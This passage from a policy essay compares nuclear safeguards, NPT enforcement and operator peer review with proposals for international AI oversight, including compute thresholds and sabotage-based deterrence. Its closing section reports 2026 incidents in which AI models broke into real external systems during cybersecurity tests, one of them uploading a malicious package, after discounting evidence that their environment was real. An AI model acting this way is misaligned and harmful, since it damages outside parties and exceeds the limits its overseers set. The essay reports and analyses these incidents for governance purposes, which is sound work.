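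In the same article, Kaplan still ranks compute as possibly the most important resource for AI research. Laboratories need chips to run trained models and to run experiments, including those that produce better algorithms. Chip accounts could therefore give a fair idea of how much AI research a country can do, even if a limit on individual training runs were out of date. How quickly a limit goes out of date also depends on its purpose. A threshold meant to cover only the most powerful models in the world can stay fairly high, because developers with the most chips benefit from better algorithms too, but one meant to keep a specific ability out of reach, such as expert help with a biological weapon, has to keep falling as algorithms improve.

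Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that an expert panel regularly revise the threshold using broad capability tests. The panel would lower it whenever a model needed less compute than before to reach a given level of performance. They point to the EU, where the European Commission can change the AI Act's threshold without a full parliamentary vote. The method is sensible, but it can only respond to models that someone has already trained and tested. The proposal therefore also includes a substantial safety margin, although a larger margin means inspecting more ordinary data centres.

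An agreement might not have to last indefinitely. *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024) argues that its purpose should be to give researchers time to learn how to control advanced AI, perhaps in a joint international laboratory that might have 10, 30 or 50 years. Chip accounting would probably provide less time. Even at the slower rate of one halving every eight months, the requirement would fall from 10^26 operations to about 3 × 10^21 in ten years, which one H100 can perform in 90 days. The trend may well slow before then, and a single H100 has too little memory to train a large model efficiently, but a treaty that relied on counting chips would probably still need another method of verification within a few years.

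## What happens when a state breaks the rules or leaves

The IAEA can find that a country has broken its safeguards agreement, but it cannot make the country stop. It can withdraw its own technical assistance and report the breach to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a penalty. An AI inspectorate that relied on the Council would have the same problem, and the two countries that lead in AI both have a veto.

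### From an inspector to the Security Council

Article XII.C of the IAEA's Statute sets out how the agency handles non-compliance. Inspectors report it to the Director General, who passes the report to the 35-member Board of Governors. The Board calls on the country to remedy the breach and reports it to the IAEA's members, the UN General Assembly and the Security Council. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case* points out that the Statute uses "shall" at every step, so in theory the process is automatic.

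The Statute does not define non-compliance, so the governments on the Board have to judge whether a failure counts and when to report it. A simple majority is enough, and no member has a veto. Carlson (2022), in *IAEA safeguards*, explains that under the standard safeguards agreement, the Board can report a country without proof of a bomb if inspectors cannot confirm that all its nuclear material has stayed out of weapons work. Requiring such proof would make the standard almost useless, because inspectors are unlikely ever to find a finished weapon. A refusal to cooperate can also count as non-compliance.

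The Security Council can order sanctions that bind every UN member. It needs nine of its 15 votes and no veto from the United States, Russia, China, Britain or France, the same five countries that the NPT recognises as nuclear-weapon states. Carlson counts six countries that the IAEA had reported by 2022:

| Country | Year of finding | Response of the Security Council | What became of the nuclear work |
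|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | 1991 | Condemned the breach; sanctions from the Gulf War were already in force | Inspectors dismantled it |
| Romania | 1992 | None | A new government had itself disclosed the old regime's experiments |
| North Korea | 1993 | Asked it to comply; first broad sanctions in 2006 | It built the bomb |
| Libya | 2004 | Welcomed its decision to disarm | Libya gave up its equipment |
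| Iran | 2005 (reported in 2006) | Sanctions from December 2006 | Enrichment continued |
| Syria | 2011 | None | Israel had bombed the suspected reactor in 2007 |

Iran is the only one of the six on which the Council imposed sanctions for nuclear violations before a war or a bomb test.

### North Korea leaves

In February 1993, after inspectors caught North Korea understating its plutonium, the IAEA demanded access to two suspected waste sites. North Korea refused, and in March gave notice that it was leaving the NPT. Article X lets any member withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. The member must explain those events and give three months' notice to the other members and the Security Council, but it does not need anyone's approval. The IAEA's Board reported North Korea to the Council on 1 April. China opposed sanctions, and in May the Council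 merely called on North Korea to reconsider.

North Korea suspended its withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect. In 1994 it agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium programme in exchange for fuel oil and two power reactors less suited to making bomb material. The freeze lasted eight years. In October 2002, American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, and the oil shipments stopped. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December and soon began extracting plutonium from about 8,000 used fuel rods that the IAEA had been monitoring since 1994.

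On 10 January 2003 North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty the next day, arguing that it had already served all but one day of its notice in 1993. The treaty's members have never formally settled whether the withdrawal was valid. The Board of the International Atomic Energy Agency reported North Korea to the UN Security Council again in February, but the Council took no action. North Korea tested its first bomb on 9 October 2006, and the Council imposed sanctions five days later.

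China and Russia voted for those sanctions and for several tougher rounds up to 2017, by which time North Korea had tested five more bombs. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored the sanctions. The Council did the least between 1993 and 2006, when pressure might still have prevented a bomb. The United States considered bombing the reactor in 1994, but this was unattractive because much of Seoul lies within range of North Korean artillery.

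### Iran stays in, without inspections

The Board found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005 and referred it to the Security Council in February 2006. MyJoyOnline, a Ghanaian news site, describes these two steps as a precedent. The Council ordered Iran to halt certain nuclear activities and imposed sanctions when Iran did not comply. The sanctions hurt Iran's economy, but Iran still went from a few hundred centrifuges in 2006 to about 19,000 in 2013.

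In a 2015 deal with six major powers, Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent, to keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium, and to accept closer inspection. In return, the UN Security Council suspended its sanctions. The deal also included a procedure, known as snapback, that prevented Russia and China from using their vetoes to protect Iran. If any party to the deal complained of a serious breach, the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them suspended, and any permanent member could veto that vote.

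The United States left the deal in May 2018, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. Iran began exceeding them in 2019 and reached 60 per cent enrichment in 2021. On 12 June 2025 the Board again found Iran in non-compliance, because Iran had failed to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States soon joined. That September, Britain, France and Germany used snapback to restore the UN sanctions, but Russia and China refused to recognise them.

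The Board took another 15 months to report the new breach to the Security Council. By then, American and Israeli strikes on 28 February 2026 had begun a second war and killed Iran's supreme leader. On 10 June the Board voted 21 to 3, with 10 abstentions, to demand access and a full account of Iran's enriched uranium. *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation* (Liechtenstein, 2026) reports that the United States had launched new airstrikes earlier that day. The Board approved the referral on 9 September by 23 votes to 3, with Russia, China and Niger opposed. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) reports that Iran, Russia and China said in a joint statement that the referral "lacks a legal basis". The Council met on 27 October, but Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) describes the referral as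 largely symbolic, since Russia or China could veto new sanctions.

By mid-November 2026 inspectors had still not returned to the bombed sites. At the Board's meeting that month, the IAEA's Director General, Rafael Grossi, reported that the only inspections in the previous quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power plant (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). Iran says it cannot discuss inspections while the American president threatens further attacks on its nuclear facilities, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). It also worries about leaks, because the United States has offered up to $20 million for information about the programme. Four Western governments replied that no technical obstacle prevents access and accused Iran of stonewalling.

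Before the 2025 strikes, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent. At 60 per cent, this stock would contain about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, enough for ten bombs after further enrichment, based on the agency's significant quantity of 25 kilograms. The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC* reports that the agency believes more than 200 kilograms of the stock remains at one site, enough for nearly five bombs.

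Destroying Iran's three known enrichment plants did not remove the danger, because enriching uranium from 60 per cent to weapons grade would take only a small plant. Producing 25 kilograms of 90 per cent enriched uranium from 60 per cent material requires about 113 separative work units. If one advanced centrifuge does five units a year, 174 of them could do this in about seven weeks. Shortly before the 2025 war, Iran told the IAEA about another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors were due to visit on the day the bombing started, and the agency still does not know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material.

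Iran was still a member of the NPT in late November 2026, though some of its politicians wanted to leave. In September, lawmakers submitted a withdrawal bill to parliament's presiding board, according to PressTV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal* (2026). That month, the Egyptian news site Vetogate (2026) quoted a member of the parliament's national security committee as saying that Iran would not withdraw, on instructions from higher officials. He thought Iran should leave only once it had a weapon, because announcing its withdrawal earlier would bring extra harm. By 23 November, several withdrawal bills were pending in parliament, and the lawmaker Ebrahim Azizi said that members had the will to pass them, according to Tserkovny (2026) in the Russian magazine *Profil*.

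It is too early to know whether the bombing prevented an Iranian weapon or made one more likely. The bombing clearly damaged the programme, but Perry World House notes that it has neither destroyed the programme nor forced Iran to negotiate it away. Israel's 1981 attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor gives some reason for concern. The historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that Iraq's nuclear weapons effort had been hesitant until then, and that the attack led Saddam Hussein to fund a much larger, secret programme. The attacks on Iran have also deprived other governments of most of the information they could get from inspectors.

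### Allies that relied on American protection

Most countries that could have built a nuclear weapon were never brought before the Security Council. An American promise to defend them, with nuclear weapons if necessary, probably mattered more to many of them than fear of inspectors. *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation* (Philipp Bleek and Eric Lorber, 2014) found statistically that countries with such a guarantee from a nuclear power were less likely to seek or acquire nuclear weapons. The United States tends to protect countries it already trusts, so some of the difference may come from its choice of allies.

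South Korea is a good example because the American security guarantee weakened and then recovered. After the United States withdrew about 20,000 troops in 1971, President Park Chung-hee started a secret weapons programme and arranged to buy a reprocessing plant from France. American officials warned that the plant would endanger both the alliance and financing for South Korea's power reactors. South Korea joined the NPT in 1975 and cancelled the purchase in 1976. The alliance reduced South Korea's need for a bomb and also gave the United States leverage over it.

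Such promises work only if the protected state believes the protector will keep them. After 1994, Ukraine gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory in exchange for assurances about its borders, but no promise to defend it. Russia invaded in 2014 and again in 2022. Most South Koreans now say in polls that they want their country to have its own nuclear weapons. In March 2026, France announced a "forward deterrence" policy to strengthen the security of other European states, which suggests that American protection alone no longer reassures them.

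Guarantees could help with AI too. Britain or Japan might feel less need to build the most powerful systems if it trusted an ally to share their benefits and protect it from attacks that used them. But no country can offer such protection to the United States or China.

### Arms control without an enforcer

AI rules that bind the United States and China would be more like the arms control treaties between Washington and Moscow than like the NPT. Those treaties had no outside enforcer. Each side inspected the other, and if one broke the rules, the other's main sanction was to stop complying too. The last of them, New START, took effect in 2011. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads on at most 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and allowed each up to 18 inspections a year.

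The inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026 without a successor. Perry World House attributes this mainly to the war in Ukraine and to American concern that the US arsenal was too small to deal with China's build-up as well as Russia. It doubts that a model designed for two superpowers can work for three. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) reports that all three countries are upgrading their arsenals, and that options under consideration include deploying more long-range weapons.

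New START was easier to check than an AI treaty would be because it counted large objects that last for decades. The United States and Russia also had long experience with such agreements. An AI treaty would have the advantage that only two countries currently lead the field, but they would be attempting it just as the older practice of mutual inspection has lapsed.

### Who could enforce AI rules on the United States and China

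The Security Council could not sanction a permanent member for breaking the rules, because that member could veto the sanctions. China and Russia have already shielded Iran, and a permanent member can shield itself even more easily. The UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes on recommending a peaceful settlement, but not when it votes on sanctions.

A treaty could copy snapback, so that penalties take effect unless the parties vote to stop them. But the United States and China would both have to agree to this in advance, and each could still ignore the penalties. Suppliers have more practical influence. For example, the Netherlands could stop ASML from selling or servicing the machines that make advanced chips. But ASML depends on American components, and Washington has used that dependence to influence Dutch export policy, so this kind of pressure would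 work much better against China than against the United States.

National governments can enforce rules quickly against their own companies, as the United States did with its export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. But a government that saw its AI industry as key to beating a rival might not want to enforce an international limit on its own companies.

States can widely accept a rule without having any way to enforce it. The Arms Control Association describes a growing consensus that humans must make any decision to launch nuclear weapons, but says that countries have not agreed on how to define this principle and have no way of holding each other to account.

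### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and entrepreneur Alexandr Wang propose a way to restrain the leading powers without an enforcer. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

They argue that if one country alone built an AI far more capable than any human, it might use the system to dominate everyone else, or lose control of it and endanger everyone. Either outcome would threaten a rival's survival, so the rival has good reason to sabotage the project first. It can start with spying and covert interference in training, move on to open cyberattacks against data centres or their power supply, and finally bomb them. A country that expects this has little to gain from racing to build superintelligence.

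Hendrycks and colleagues think this situation already exists, because data centres are large, fragile and hard to hide. To make it more stable, they propose that governments tell each other which projects they consider intolerable and how they would respond, keep data centres away from cities, and give rivals enough information to avoid attacks based on false alarms. An AI inspectorate could supply some of that information, but rival governments would do the enforcing.

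Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the think tank RAND criticised the comparison between mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) and nuclear deterrence in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). Mutual assured destruction discourages an attack because the victim can retaliate. Under MAIM, a country has to act before its rival succeeds, which rewards early attacks and gives both sides a reason to hide their projects. In a crisis, each might decide that waiting is more dangerous than attacking.

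In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), political scientist Jason Ross Arnold focuses on what rivals can observe about each other. The success of the Chinese company DeepSeek in early 2025 surprised many American observers, which suggests that a government could misjudge how close a rival was. It would act too late if it underestimated the rival, and might start a war over an ordinary commercial model if it overestimated the rival. Better algorithms add to the problem because a project that needs fewer chips is harder to find and to destroy.

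Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that the argument does not depend on a close match with mutual assured destruction. They say a rival would not have to detect superintelligence itself. It could look for a large effort to automate AI research, which would need many chips and involve many people who might talk. They add that a country may be more careful if it is unsure what will provoke an attack. This is a reasonable answer for projects on the scale of today's largest data centres, but it does little to reduce the danger of a false alarm.

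The attacks on Iran are the closest thing to a test of MAIM, and they support it only partly. Israel and the United States were willing to bomb a rival's programme, but years of sabotage and the threat of bombing had not deterred Iran from enriching uranium to 60 per cent. The attacks destroyed the plants but left the uranium unaccounted for. An attack on a data centre could similarly leave intact the researchers' knowledge and copies of the weights stored elsewhere. Iran also had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, whereas the United States and China both have them. Covert sabotage between those two is therefore far more plausible than air strikes, but it usually causes shorter delays.

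### Brundage's argument from Iran

In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, Miles Brundage, who formerly worked on policy at OpenAI, draws a different conclusion from the same case. He supports an AI inspectorate and thinks it may be necessary for some purposes, but not sufficient to prevent international crises.

Brundage thinks such a body needs access and credibility. It would have to know where the largest data centres are, check that chips and weights are not leaving them unnoticed, and audit the systems inside against safety and security standards. It would also need an expert, international staff whom nearly every government accepts as neutral. He considers this quite achievable, and expects the compute supply chain to be easier to monitor than the nuclear one, since there is only one TSMC and one ASML.

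The IAEA largely had both qualities in Iran. Brundage writes that hardly anyone doubted its main conclusions, yet "bombs are still falling". Accurate facts did not settle what governments should do about a country that thought it would be safer with a bomb, or at least with the option of one. Brundage expects the same problem with AI if a country refuses to follow the rules, or if the rules cover only the few extreme risks that everyone could agree on.

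He also describes a "last mile" problem. Inspectors can measure large-scale enrichment, but they find it much harder to tell whether a government has decided to build a weapon. The United States and Israel apparently disagreed about whether Iran had. An AI inspectorate might track the ten largest data centres but miss the thousandth. It might also fail to notice that a company had switched off an important safety feature because the feature was slowing down automated research.

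Inspection can still be useful. Common minimum standards could assure each competitor that the others were taking basic precautions, so nobody would have to abandon caution to keep up. Brundage also thinks the crisis might never have happened if the 2015 deal had survived. If so, the American decision to leave it was a larger failure than anything the IAEA did. Events since the 2025 strikes have strengthened his argument in one respect. Governments disagreed about Iran's intentions at the time, and now they also do not know where all its uranium is, because inspectors can supply facts only while the country lets them in.

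### How much time an inspectorate would buy

Specialists use "breakout time" for the period between a decision to build a nuclear weapon and having one, though many estimates count only the time needed to produce enough bomb material. The 2015 deal aimed to keep Iran about a year away, so that other governments would have time to respond. The nuclear record also indicates how long they take:

| Interval | Length |
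|---|---|
| North Korea: first finding of non-compliance to first bomb test | 13½ years |
| North Korea: announcement of withdrawal to first bomb test | 3¾ years |
| Iran: 2005 finding to first UN sanctions | 15 months |
| Iran: 2025 finding to referral | 15 months |
| Notice required to leave the NPT | 3 months |
| Delay before snapback restored sanctions on Iran | 30 days |
| Claude Fable 5 to Claude Fable 5.2 | 5 months |

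At the pace of those two Anthropic releases, a company could bring out three models in the 15 months that the IAEA's Board took to refer Iran. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, the compute needed for a given capability would fall to about a ninth over those 15 months. A training run that needed 32,000 H100 chips at the time of the finding would need about 3,400 by the referral.

The gap between model releases is only a rough guide, because a new model is not necessarily dangerous. The time a country would need to reach a forbidden capability after deciding to break an agreement matters more. Building a large data centre first would probably take a year or more, and satellites could see the construction. But a country that already had one for permitted work could start a forbidden 90-day training run immediately. If it gave three months' notice under a clause like Article X when it started,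 it could finish the run at about the time its obligations ended.

Brundage thinks some critical changes to an AI system might take hours, minutes or seconds, while the most dangerous activities might still take months. Nobody yet knows which estimate is closer. He suggests trustworthy AI auditors might help inspectors keep up. Even with faster detection, governments would still have to agree on a response, which took them more than a year in both of Iran's cases. An AI agreement would therefore need penalties settled in advance, as with snapback, and a longer notice period for leaving than the NPT's three months.

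## How civilian operators share safety lessons

Companies that run nuclear power plants inspect each other's sites, report their own mistakes and pass the lessons on to operators abroad. They do most of this voluntarily, and they started only after serious accidents. AI companies took some similar steps in 2026, but they compete much more directly and have no agreed way to measure safety.

### Three Mile Island and the founding of INPO

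On 28 March 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania stuck open and let cooling water escape. Because of misleading instrument readings, the operators thought the reactor had too much water and turned down the emergency supply. About half the core melted, but little radiation escaped.

Eighteen months before the accident at Three Mile Island, the equivalent valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The operators there made the same mistake, but their reactor was running at low power and they noticed in time. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had supplied both reactors, urged the company to warn its other customers, but it had not done so by the time of the accident.

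The presidential commission that investigated the Three Mile Island accident told the industry to set and police its own standards, alongside stricter government rules. In December 1979 the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The political scientist Joseph Rees called his history of INPO *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), because the utilities had realised that an accident at the worst plant could ruin all of them. The US commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill studied INPO as a possible model for offshore drilling. Its chapter *Changing Business as Usual* (2011) quotes Rees's finding that each utility had previously behaved like an "island unto itself".

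### Soviet secrecy and Chernobyl

Soviet engineers also had warnings before Chernobyl, but officials treated accidents as state secrets. The RBMK, the type of reactor at Chernobyl, used graphite to slow neutrons and water to carry away heat. The water also absorbed some neutrons, so the reaction sped up when the water boiled into steam. Each control rod had a graphite section below the part that absorbed neutrons. As a fully raised rod began to descend, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the core, so an emergency shutdown could increase the power for a few seconds.

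A 1975 accident at an RBMK near Leningrad showed how unstable the design could be at low power, but staff at other plants learned little about it. In 1983, start-up tests at Ignalina in Lithuania exposed a problem with the control rods. According to *INSAG-7* (1992), a report by the IAEA's advisory group on nuclear safety, the designer told the other plants about the problem and promised changes but did not make them, and the plants did not change their operating instructions. On 26 April 1986, operators at Chernobyl were running a test at low power with nearly all the rods raised. They pressed the emergency shutdown button, and the reactor exploded within seconds.

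Secrecy was only part of the cause. The operators had broken rules and switched off protective systems, and the Ignalina result had reached other plants in some form without anyone acting on it. But secrecy also distorted the lesson afterwards. At an IAEA meeting in Vienna that August, the Soviet delegation gave a long and unusually candid account, but still put most of the blame on the operators. The advisory group's first report largely accepted this. *INSAG-7*, published six years after the accident, finally shifted much of the blame to the design.

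### Two conventions and an operators' association

The Soviet government announced nothing until the evening of 28 April, after workers at a Swedish power plant had detected the fallout. Within five months, governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. It requires a country responsible for an accident that could send dangerous amounts of radioactive material across a border to immediately tell the IAEA and the countries at risk what happened, where and when. The convention does not cover near misses, so the Soviet Union would not have had to report the Ignalina tests, which released nothing.

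To deal with near misses themselves, plant operators met in Moscow in May 1989 and launched the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), modelled on INPO. Within two years, staff from every nuclear plant in the former Soviet Union had visited plants in the West, and Western staff had visited every Soviet plant. The World Nuclear Association's *Cooperation in Nuclear Power* reports that WANO has 115 member operators in 34 countries. When something goes wrong, the operator sends an account to its regional centre, which checks that it is clear and complete and then distributes it to all members. If other plants may need to act immediately, the operator can send a notice before anyone knows the full cause and follow it with an analysis.

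Governments adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety in 1994. Each member reports on how it keeps its power plants safe, and the others review the report. The convention relies on a common interest in safety and has no sanctions, according to the World Nuclear Association. All the national reports became public for the first time in 2017.

### A peer review from first visit to insurance bill

INPO evaluates each American plant about every two years. *Changing Business as Usual* describes a typical team of 20. A third are permanent inspectors, another third are on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest come from other utilities just for that visit. The team spends two weeks studying the plant's data and two more on site, where it examines maintenance, engineering and training and watches the operators handle emergencies in a simulator. INPO avoids checklists because it does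 not want plants to treat safety as ticking boxes.

Writing and reviewing the report takes another week or two. It goes to the plant's managers and the utility's chief executive, and the plant has to reply with a plan to fix the problems. INPO posts lessons of wider interest on a private website without naming the plant. It does not publish its assessments, but it notifies the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), if it finds serious problems.

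Once a year, INPO's president gathers the chief executives of the utilities in a private room and reveals every site's grade, from 1 (best) to 5. When the oil spill commission studied the system, about 40 per cent of sites had a 1 and 10 to 15 per cent had a 3 or 4. An executive whose plant gets a 4 must explain it to the others on the spot. A 5 leads to a shutdown, but no site had received one since the late 1980s. At dinner, INPO congratulates the plants with a 1 in front of everyone.

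The grades also affect what a utility pays for insurance. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, the industry's mutual insurer, covers damage to plants and interruptions to their output. It can read the grades at INPO's office but not copy them, and it charges plants with the best grades less. A utility that left INPO would have to show the insurer that it had equivalent oversight, and *Changing Business as Usual* reports that none had ever tried.

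INPO acquired this influence gradually. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* reports that in its first 15 years INPO persuaded some companies to close plants or delay start-up until they had dealt with safety problems. From December 1984 its inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, including staff asleep on the job, and their concerns prompted the NRC to order a shutdown. A panel convened by INPO then condemned the owner's plan for restarting the plant, and several top executives lost their jobs in 1988. INPO's influence therefore came partly from the NRC's power to close the plant.

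A WANO review follows the same pattern across borders. The trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International describes teams with members from several countries and, where possible, from every regional centre. The leader must have reached plant manager level. WANO's *Peer review* sets out a four-year cycle with a follow-up after two years. Each plant has also received a confidential numerical rating since at least 2018, according to the Nuclear Plant Journal (2018). If an operator ignores the report, WANO makes follow-up visits and may eventually confront the company's board. WANO's sanctions are weaker than INPO's because its members answer to many regulators and legal systems.

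Confidentiality encourages people to be frank with reviewers, but it also lets operators choose what the public hears. In July 2026, for example, a 13-person peer review team from WANO's Moscow centre spent two weeks at Russia's floating nuclear power plant. World Nuclear News' *Peer review of floating nuclear plant* (2026) reports in its headline that the review ranked the plant "on par with Russia's top units", but the account comes from Rosatom, the state corporation that owns the plant.

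### Fewer shutdowns and several possible reasons

American plants have become much more reliable since INPO began. INPO's chief executive told the oil spill commission in 2010 that the typical plant had gone from seven automatic shutdowns a year in the early 1980s to none. Plants' output had also risen from 63 to 91 per cent of the maximum, and workers' radiation exposure had fallen to about a sixth of what it was. The NRC counted about 530 unplanned shutdowns in 1985 and reported in the late 2000s that the number had fallen nearly tenfold. Such shutdowns put extreme stress on equipment, so their number is a reasonable indicator of safety as well as reliability.

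It is much harder to establish how much of this INPO caused. *Learning by Accident?* (David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, 1996) estimates that the risk of an unplanned outage at a running plant fell substantially after Three Mile Island, but it describes the reforms of that period as led by the NRC. The NRC's reforms and INPO's evaluations reached the whole industry in the same years, so researchers have no group of plants that experienced only one of them. Financial incentives probably helped too. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) found that safety improved at plants after regulated utilities sold them to companies that earned more by keeping them running.

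Serious accidents are a more direct measure, but they are too rare to prove much. American reactors have run for roughly 4,500 reactor-years since 1979 without another meltdown. If the true risk were one meltdown in every 1,500 reactor-years, the chance of seeing none would be about e^(−4500/1500), or 5 per cent. The clean record therefore makes a higher risk unlikely, but even one in 1,500 would mean a meltdown every 15 years on average in a fleet of 100 reactors. Reviews can also miss serious damage. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse found that leaking acid had eaten through about 15 centimetres of steel in the reactor's lid and left only a thin inner lining. The corrosion had gone on for years without INPO or the NRC noticing it.

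The costs explain why utilities support INPO. Its 2010 budget of $99 million came to about $950,000 for each of the country's 104 reactors. An INPO executive told Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, that recovering from even a very simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million. INPO would therefore pay for itself, even allowing for inflation, if it prevented one such shutdown per reactor about every five years.

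### What Fukushima exposed

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut off grid power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and a tsunami about 14 metres high flooded its emergency generators. Three reactor cores melted. The owner, TEPCO, had prepared the plant for a tsunami of 5.7 metres. Its engineers had calculated in 2008 that one could reach 15.7 metres, but managers asked for more research instead of building defences.

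In December 1999 a storm flooded part of the Blayais nuclear plant near Bordeaux and disabled some of its safety equipment. James Acton and Mark Hibbs argue in *Why Fukushima Was Preventable* (2012) that European operators improved their flood defences afterwards, and that TEPCO, which ran Fukushima Daiichi, and its regulator fell short of international good practice. TEPCO could have learned from Blayais, but operators are not obliged to apply the lessons others share, and they may not do so, especially when the remedy is expensive and the danger seems remote.

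Before the 2011 Fukushima accident, reviews by the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) covered how people ran a plant but not its design or location, so reviewers could approve of a plant's operation without checking its sea wall. WANO denied that the accident was its own failure but admitted to "gaps". In October 2011 its members agreed to cover design upgrades and preparations for severe accidents, to hold reviews every four years instead of at least every six, and to introduce sanctions. The plan required nearly three times as many staff.

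WANO sent recommendations to its members six days after the accident, and within two months every other nuclear plant in the world had replied in detail. WANO now also monitors plants between visits. *WANO Increases Ability To Monitor Nuclear Plant Performance And Predict Trends* (Dalton, 2026) describes a system that uses AI tools to track about 60 indicators, such as maintenance backlogs, at more than 400 reactors each quarter.

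### Safety work during the war in Ukraine

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 tested whether operators would keep cooperating. Ukrainian plants had belonged to WANO's Moscow centre since the association began. Interfax's *World Association of Nuclear Operators transfers all Ukrainian NPPs to Paris Center* (2022) reports that on 31 March WANO's board transferred them to its Paris centre at the Ukrainian operator's request. The closed Chernobyl plant followed in July, according to Chornobyl NPP's *ChNPP changes its affiliation to the WANO Paris Centre* (2022).

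Russian operators stayed in the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), although the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency, a body of governments, had suspended Russia by May 2022 (Interfax-Ukraine, *Russia's membership in OECD Nuclear Energy Agency suspended*). Moscow remains one of WANO's four regional centres. In April 2026, the Moscow centre held a meeting on repair documents for staff from plants in Russia, India, China, Turkey, Armenia and Belarus (Construction World, *Global Nuclear Experts Collaborate on Equipment Repair*, 2026). The American industry also remains a member. Admiral Bob Willard, president of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), told a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) conference that he carries the industry's proxy in WANO (NRC, *Special plenary session transcript*, 2026).

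The London think tank RUSI objects to this kind of arrangement. RUSI's *In Nuclear Organisations, Russia Continues to Wield Outsized Influence* argues that Russia uses international nuclear bodies to extend its influence and has kept leading positions in several despite a "brazen disregard for nuclear safety". The case for keeping Russia in WANO is that a Russian accident would harm neighbouring countries whatever they thought of Russia's government. Both points seem right. Cooperation on routine matters such as repairs has survived, though partly because Ukrainian and Russian operators no longer share a regional centre.

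It has done much less for the Zaporizhzhia plant in southern Ukraine, Europe's largest, which Russian troops seized in March 2022. The IAEA has kept a small team there since that September. The team can report on damage, staffing and power supply but cannot order either army to stop fighting. The agency's practical successes include the local ceasefires it negotiated in autumn 2025 so that crews could repair the plant's power lines. The plant had lost all outside power and had run its cooling on diesel generators for a month.

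The Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant remained in danger in 2026. Teslova (2026), in *Rosatom chief, UN nuclear watchdog director general discuss Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant's safety*, reports that the heads of Rosatom and the IAEA met in Vienna in September. Rosatom, which is a party to the conflict, claimed that more than 750 Ukrainian drone and artillery attacks had killed 20 people in four and a half months. In a summary reposted in nuclear-news' *ROSATOM report* (2026), the environmental group Bellona concludes that the plant's occupation has exposed gaps in the international mechanisms for such a conflict. For example, the 1986 and 1994 conventions deal with accidents and national regulation, but neither covers how an occupying army should treat a reactor.

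### AI models that broke into real systems

In 2026 three AI companies disclosed failures that the nuclear industry would have treated as significant events. Anthropic reported four between 30 July and 9 September. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but found no attempt at concealment.

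Meta and Google then confirmed similar incidents, reported in CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) in August and The Indian Express' *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026) in September. An early private alert might have led the other laboratories to check their test environments, as a warning about Davis-Besse might have helped the operators at Three Mile Island. It might also have come too late, since the other break-ins may already have happened when the first was noticed.

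Like a WANO analysis report, Anthropic's assessment explains a cause and admits an error of judgement. It is also public, whereas WANO circulates its reports only to members. But WANO's reviewers can visit a power plant to check whether it has applied a lesson, and no outside team does this at the other laboratories.

AI companies have some private channels as well. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, agreed in 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. That summer OpenAI and Anthropic also ran safety tests on each other's models and published the results. This is the closest the industry has come to peer review, but an INPO team would also have looked at how each company trained its staff, ran its tests and dealt with known problems.

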